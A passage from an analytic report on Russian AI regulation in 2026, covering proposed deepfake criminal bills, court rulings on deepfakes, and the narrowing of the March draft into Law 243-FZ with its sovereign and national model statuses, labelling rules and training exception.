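Anyone introducing a bill to amend the Criminal Code must first obtain opinions from the government and the Supreme Court, and neither welcomed this one. The government said that other branches of law do not yet regulate "identity substitution" technologies, so putting the term into criminal law would create a serious risk that courts would apply the law incorrectly. The Supreme Court pointed to the small number of criminal cases involving AI and thought it would be better to add deepfakes to the definitions of specific offences such as fraud, according to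 Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Думу внесен законопроект* (2026).

The Supreme Court's preference is close to the design of the 2024 bill, which the sponsors had moved away from. The government's objection is harder to meet, because the government says that rules outside criminal law are missing, and redrafting the criminal provision cannot supply them. Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko cited the government's opinions of July 2024 and August 2025 on similar proposals and said that its position had not changed.

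Two weeks later the Investigative Committee, which handles Russia's most serious criminal cases, announced a broader draft. It would treat the use of AI, or of information and communication technologies in general, as an aggravating circumstance (Life.ru, *СК предложил ужесточить наказание за преступления с применением ИИ*, 2026). Duma deputy Alexander Tolmachev told Life.ru that nobody would be punished merely for using AI. That addresses one concern, but almost every telephone or online fraud uses communication technology, so the wider category would do little to single out the most dangerous cases.

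Another bill to toughen penalties for crimes committed with AI and deepfakes reached the Duma by 12 August, Vedomosti (2026) reported in *В Госдуму внесли проект об ужесточении наказания за дипфейки*. The Duma's legislation committee approved a ban on AI-generated images of people in election campaigning, with an exception for candidates, according to Profile's *Комитет Думы одобрил запрет на ИИ-образы людей в предвыборной агитации*.

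On 17 August, four Communist deputies, Nina Ostanina, Sergei Obukhov, Alexei Kornienko and Mikhail Matveev, proposed amending the new AI law so that whoever provides access to a large foundation model must label the material that people create or alter with it. The government would decide what the label looks like and where it goes (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Контент, созданный фундаментальными моделями ИИ, предложили маркировать*, 2026).

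Labels could help people who see synthetic videos online, but they would have done little for the mother in the example. The labelling duty would apply only to models with at least a billion parameters that can serve as the basis for other software. Many voice-cloning programs are smaller and more specialised, and a fraudster can run one at home without a provider. Someone who hears the voice over the phone also would not see a label on the file.

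None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

### Whether new offences are needed

Supporters of heavier penalties point to fraud. Anton Tkachev, first deputy chair of the Duma's information policy committee, backed the Investigative Committee's idea of making the use of AI an aggravating circumstance because fraudsters use it, according to Zvezda's *В Госдуме поддержали идею сделать ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников* (2026). Vedernikov argues that a fake voice or video makes it much easier to convince the victim.

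The facial recognition company VisionLabs had found about 900 unique deepfakes in Russia by September 2026, a tenfold rise in two and a half years (Izvestia, *Поймали в нейросети*, 2026). The figure counts different fakes, not victims or losses, so it does not measure harm directly. The recent cases that drew the most attention involved regional governors, which suggests that some of the growth is related to politics. Better detection could also explain part of the growth.

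CNews's *Дипфейки для обмана пользователей мошенниками стали массовыми* (2026) reports that making a deepfake has become 100 times cheaper. That would explain why more criminals can afford the technology, but it does not show how many of them succeed or whether longer sentences would deter them.

The Supreme Court's remark about the small number of cases suggests that the crime is rare but does not prove it. If police catch only the person who collected the money, the case file may contain no mention of a deepfake. Official crime records would be a better guide than counts by security companies. Alikhadzhiyeva writes that prosecutors' statistics have provided for deepfakes since an order of December 2022, so it would be sensible to publish those numbers before changing the Criminal Code.

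Opponents think the existing offences are enough. The criminal lawyer Leonid Golovko, whom Alikhadzhiyeva quotes, argues that fraud remains fraud whether the deception is spoken, made by phone or supported by a fake video, and that software is only a tool of the people who make the fakes. He is right about the voice-cloning case, where the main obstacle is finding the culprits and a longer sentence would not help. His argument applies less to the son, who may have no clear remedy for the use of his voice. The voice bill therefore fills a more obvious gap than the criminal bills.

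Some lawyers would go further and punish the making of deepfakes. Alikhadzhiyeva rejects this because many deepfakes are harmless. Filmmakers have recreated dead actors, and a malaria charity used the technology to make David Beckham look old and speak nine languages. Others note that with a separate offence, someone who fabricated pornography could face two charges for the same act.

Any such offence would also need a definition. Vladimir Nikishin, who heads an institute for information and media security at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, says in a 2026 presentation, *Регулирование генеративного ИИ*, that the lack of a common definition makes it difficult to design effective rules. LDPR's latest bill partly avoids this difficulty by covering AI "or other technical means". A prosecutor would not have to prove which software the offender used, but the bill could then also cover a conventional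 photomontage.

### Deepfakes in court

The best-known Russian ruling on a deepfake concerns copyright. Agenda Media Group made a 31-second comic video in which a man with the face of Keanu Reeves keeps checking that he has switched off his iron. A company called Business Analytics used the video in advertising without permission, and the rights holder, ReFace Technology, sued. Business Analytics argued that copyright did not cover a video made with deepfake technology.

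In November 2023 the Moscow Arbitration Court rejected this argument in case No. A40-200471/23 and awarded 500,000 roubles. It treated the technology as an extra editing tool, since people had written the script, filmed the scenes and recorded the sound. An appeal court agreed in April 2024, and the Intellectual Property Court upheld the result in August. The dispute was between two companies over a video, so the courts did not have to decide whether anyone needed Reeves's consent. The reasoning also offers little guidance on clips generated entirely by software.

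Courts also hear claims that real-looking evidence is fake. Alikhadzhiyeva describes dismissed law enforcement officers who claimed that someone had doctored photographs and videos of them in uniform, and cites a July 2023 ruling by the Eighth Cassation Court. Such claims are easy to make but expensive to check. If deepfakes become common, judges will need forensic experts to expose forgeries and authenticate real recordings.

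### What the government has promised

When the Duma passed the AI law in July 2026, Grigorenko said the government was already working on measures to stop fraud that uses deepfakes (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). On 7 September he said a third package of measures against online fraud might reach the Duma by the end of the year, according to Profile's *Третий пакет мер против кибермошенников может быть внесен в Думу до конца года*. It is unclear how much of that package concerns deepfakes, or whether the government had submitted it by early December.

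The government's earlier plans focused on the phone networks and payments that fraudsters depend on. A policy document approved on 30 December 2024 called for a platform where police, banks and telephone companies could exchange information, and a way to freeze suspicious payments quickly. The government's draft law of August 2025 proposed databases where mobile operators would record the identifiers of customers' devices (Правительство РФ, *О внесении изменений в отдельные законодательные акты*, 2025). In the voice-cloning case, a quick freeze could save the mother's money even if nobody identified the caller, which none of the criminal bills could do.

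## From the broad draft of March 2026 to Law 243-FZ

On 18 March 2026, the Digital Development Ministry published a single draft law covering labels, liability and copyright. It applied to the whole cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems in Russia, according to BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). By late June, the government had reduced it to a short bill on large models.

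### What the March draft contained

The draft set out separate duties for the developer of a model, the operator of a system, the owner of a service and the user. According to the law firm KKMP, a company was an operator if it used someone else's model through a programming interface or built its own filters and prompts around it. It was also a service owner if it gave outsiders access, and a developer if it trained a model or adapted an open one. A bank that adapted an open model for a chatbot on its website could therefore have held three roles at once.

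Only trusted models were to have full access to sensitive work. They had to pass an inspection, including by the FSB, before operating in the public sector or critical infrastructure, according to www1.ru's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026). The ministry also planned to limit foreign models in medicine, public administration and critical infrastructure, www1.ru reported. Sovereign and national models had to come entirely from Russian citizens and companies and use data from Russian sources. This condition was severe because developers usually train large models on text from all over the internet.

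An earlier version of the law required a label on all AI-generated content. It also required AI services with more than 500,000 Russian users to store user data in Russia, according to the Gaidar Institute's site, iep.ru.

A revised draft in May also let the government, with the central bank's agreement, require banks to use sovereign or national models, and it made owners and operators responsible for the information security of their systems, www1.ru (2026) reported.

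### Why the draft shrank

The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which reviews changes to the Civil Code, objected that parts of the draft contradicted the code and undermined the foundations of copyright. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the later cuts to this criticism. The drafters abandoned, among other things, a plan to make originality a criterion for copyright protection. The Civil Code defines an author as a person whose creative work produced the result. An originality test applies to the result itself, so it could have protected material that nobody created.

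There is less public evidence of what companies told the ministry, but the draft would clearly have burdened them. Denuo notes that many Russian businesses build their products on open Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Under the draft, these businesses would have faced an inspection before selling to sensitive sectors, had little chance of national status and had to label everything their systems produced.

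The revised bill had only 13 articles. According to a press review on the Hungarian site wigner.hu, the ministry said that later sector-specific legislation would cover compulsory labels, copyright disputes and the details of liability. *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (www1.ru, 2026) reported that subordinate acts would cover these questions. The ministry's version is more plausible for liability and copyright, because a government resolution cannot override the Civil Code.

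| Subject | March draft | Law 243-FZ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Large foundation models | Narrowed |
| Sovereign and national models | Entirely Russian, with data from Russian sources | National models may use open foreign components | Kept, but softened |
| Traditional values | One of seven principles | A check that both kinds of model must pass | Kept |
| Trusted models | Inspection and a register | No such category | Removed |
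| Foreign models | Limits in sensitive sectors and a ban on cross-border AI | Government may require Russian models in fields it chooses | Softened |
| Labels | Compulsory for all AI content | Optional for the user | Softened |
| Copyright in AI output | New rules, including an originality test | Providers tell users who owns the rights | Removed |
| Liability | Detailed division among participants | A general clause without specific penalties | Removed |
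| Planned start | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2026 and 1 March 2027 | Brought forward |

The government introduced Bill No. 1271570-8 on 25 June, and the Duma passed it in its second and third readings on 8 July. The Federation Council approved it on 17 July, and the president signed it on 26 July. The official legal portal published it the same day, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

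The public could comment on the March draft from 18 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law on Fundamentals*. The bill that reached the Duma was very different from that draft. Speaker Vyacheslav Volodin said the Duma would have to return to the law's main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).

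### Which models the law covers

A large foundation model must perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or better than that of humans, serve many purposes and be usable as a basis for other software. It must also have at least 1 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

The threshold is low enough that the law covers nearly every general-purpose language model of commercial interest, since businesses use models with 3 billion parameters and above, according to Denuo. The law leaves out specialised systems such as computer vision and website recommendations. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 Concept, under which restrictions were to depend on the risk of harm. For example, the law is likely to cover a small chatbot but not a program that reads X-rays, even though a program that misreads them can do more damage.

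### Sovereign and national status

For both statuses, the developer must be a Russian company. The state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must control more than 50% of the company's votes, directly or indirectly. The model must process requests and store data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian companies. It must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", as Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) translates the phrase.

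For sovereign status, the Russian developer must carry out every stage of the work and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the training and the initial parameter values.

The developer of a national model can use foreign components, even another foundation model, if they come with an open licence. But the developer must determine and change the model's essential characteristics, such as its structure, software and adjustable parameters. The government draws up the exact list of these characteristics. When the government published criteria in August, CNews reported that many AI companies would not qualify.

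Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures and write operating rules that cover restrictions, updates and decommissioning. They must also keep enough technical documentation for someone to assess the model's security. A company that never seeks either status has none of these duties, even if millions of people use its model. The law therefore provides little general protection against unsafe models.

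Every provider of a large foundation model must tell users who owns the rights to the output and on what terms they can use and save it. This notice does not determine whether copyright protects the output.

### Whether labels are compulsory

Law 243-FZ does not require users to label AI-generated content, but it does require some companies to give them the means to do so. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (sl.legal, 2026) describes the labelling framework as voluntary but also lists "content labelling requirements" among the rules that start in March 2027. Those requirements apply to providers and platforms.

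The provider of a large foundation model must make it possible to add a warning to audio, video or images, regardless of the size of the provider's audience. The user and the provider agree on the warning's wording and placement.

The threshold of 500,000 users applies to the platforms where people post the material. According to Pepeliaev Group, a platform must meet all four of these conditions: people use it to create personal pages and share information, they do so in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples, it can carry advertising aimed at consumers in Russia, and more than 500,000 users in Russia visit it within 24 hours. These conditions closely follow the existing definition of a social network in Russian information law.

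The Communist deputies' bill of August 2026 supports this reading, since they would have had little reason to propose compulsory labels if the law already required them.

### Training on other people's works

The Concept left open the terms for training AI on protected works. Article 10 of the new law sets them for sovereign and national models. Developers of these models can analyse protected works and copy them briefly into a computer's memory without the rights holder's consent, provided they obtained the copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without technical barriers such as a paywall. The law does not mention payment, and Denuo assumes that the use is free. If the material contains personal data, the developer still needs a legal basis to process it.

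The exception applies only to "short-term" copying. Developers usually keep their training data so that they can train new versions, and the developer of a sovereign model must be able to repeat the training. A company probably could not do that reliably after deleting the data.

The exception covers the training of a sovereign or national model, but a model can receive that status only after it is built. If officials then refuse the status, rights holders could argue that the exception never applied. The government could reduce this risk by letting developers apply for provisional status before training.

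Other developers remain under ordinary copyright law. They may need contracts with rights holders even for material on open websites, according to linux.org.ru's *Госдума России приняла закон* (2026), which quotes the paragraph that creates the exception. The exception gives companies with a status a considerable advantage that has little to do with whether their models are safer.

### When Russian models can become compulsory

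The government can decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko's office said in June that such models would be introduced first at significant critical infrastructure facilities, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. The law does not list the sectors, so the government can extend the requirement without another vote in parliament.

The general organisational provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on status, labels, copyright, user notices and developers' duties start on 1 March 2027. If the government reserves a sector for Russian models, organisations there can keep using other models until 1 September 2032, provided they were already using them on 1 March 2027 and the data stays in Russia. Companies therefore have a reason to install open foreign models before March 2027, since they could then keep using them for another five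 and a half years.

### A company with a 49% foreign shareholder

Suppose a Russian founder owns 51% of a software company and a foreign investor owns 49%. The company downloads an open Chinese model with 30 billion parameters, trains it further on Russian legal texts and offers it to law firms and public bodies.

The company passes the ownership test if its Russian founder holds 51% of the votes and has no other nationality. Denuo points out that the wording allows for joint ventures with foreign partners. The result is less certain if three Russian founders hold 17% each, because none of them controls a majority. They might need an agreement giving one of them control of the votes.

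The model cannot be sovereign because a Chinese company carried out the first stages of development and the Russian company cannot reproduce them. Buying out the foreign investor would not change this.

A company that starts from a Chinese model may be able to obtain national status. The model must have an open licence, which the company should check for restrictions on commercial use, and must run in a Russian-owned data centre in Russia. The ministry told CNews that national models are trained in Russia, so the company would be wise to do its own training there too.

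The hardest test is control over the essential characteristics. The Chinese developer chose the original structure, but the Russian company has all the parameters and can change them. Under the ministry's November proposals, a developer must be able to retrain a national model freely, even in ways that alter its functions. A downloaded model with a suitable licence should meet that condition, but a model available only through a foreign provider's interface would not.

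The company would still have to pass the values check and persuade the security agencies, who might object to the foreign investor even though the ownership test allows one. If it failed, it could keep selling to law firms. It could lose public bodies as customers if the government reserved that market for Russian models, although those using the product by 1 March 2027 might have until 2032 to replace it.

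### The draft implementing rules of November 2026

On 27 November the ministry published draft implementing rules for consultation. It plans to bring most of them into force on 1 March 2027. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes the procedure, based on the ministry's announcement.

A developer would first submit its model to the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The institute, which the ministry describes as an independent testing laboratory, would check the model against the law and its "cultural context". After receiving the institute's report, the developer would apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and ask the security agencies to approve the application. The government's commission on digital development would make the final decision, on the recommendation of its subcommission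 on AI.

Successful models would go into a public register and get priority for state support. Their developers could use ready-made state datasets and request data not yet in the catalogue, but they would not get personal data or legally protected secrets.

The security agencies' role restores an important part of the trusted-model scheme that the government had dropped in June. The new procedure is broader in one respect, because it applies to every sovereign or national model, even if the developer does not intend it for critical infrastructure. It is unclear on what grounds the agencies could refuse approval or whether a developer could appeal.

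An expert told Business FM that the rules could slow the development of Russian models by creating bureaucratic obstacles (*Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ*, 2026). If each updated version had to go through all the stages again, a developer might keep an older, less secure version in service to avoid the delay. The government had made a similar complaint about medical software in 2020.

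### The case for and against domestic control

Domestic control makes most sense where losing access to a model would be dangerous. A hospital or power company that relies on a foreign service could lose access because of sanctions or the supplier's decision, and its data would be outside Russia. Running a downloaded model in a Russian data centre removes much of this risk, even if the model is Chinese, because the developer cannot take back the copy.

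National status therefore achieves much of what the government wants at far lower cost than sovereign status. But it would leave Russian companies dependent on Chinese developers to keep publishing new models. If the Chinese developers stopped, existing copies would still work but would soon fall behind. Developers of sovereign models would be better prepared for that, though they would still need advanced chips. Neither status depends on where the chips come from.

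The effect on competition is a more serious problem. A company with a status can train on protected works, use state data, get priority for subsidies and sell to customers that its rivals may not be able to serve, and each advantage makes the others easier to keep. The Gaidar Institute expects the data-centre requirement to make companies spend heavily on buying and renting servers, and reports that 58% of large and medium-sized companies already call high costs an obstacle to adopting AI. Batulin, an expert quoted by linux.org.ru, worries that a growing number of implementing rules will be hardest on small developers. The national category helps them somewhat, since adapting an open model costs much less than training one from scratch.

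The values check also gives the state influence over what models tell people. A 2022 presidential decree lists the traditional values, which include patriotism, strong families and historical memory. A laboratory can test fairly objectively whether a model helps users make explosives, but not whether its answers respect historical memory. Developers who cannot predict the result will probably make their models avoid sensitive subjects altogether. They can choose not to seek a status, but they would then lose the copyright exception and possibly their public-sector customers.

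The values check also does not make it harder for a foreign supplier to switch off a hospital's software. Requiring only the models used in critical infrastructure to run in Russia and pass a security review would provide most of the protection, without giving officials a say in how a chatbot answers questions about history.
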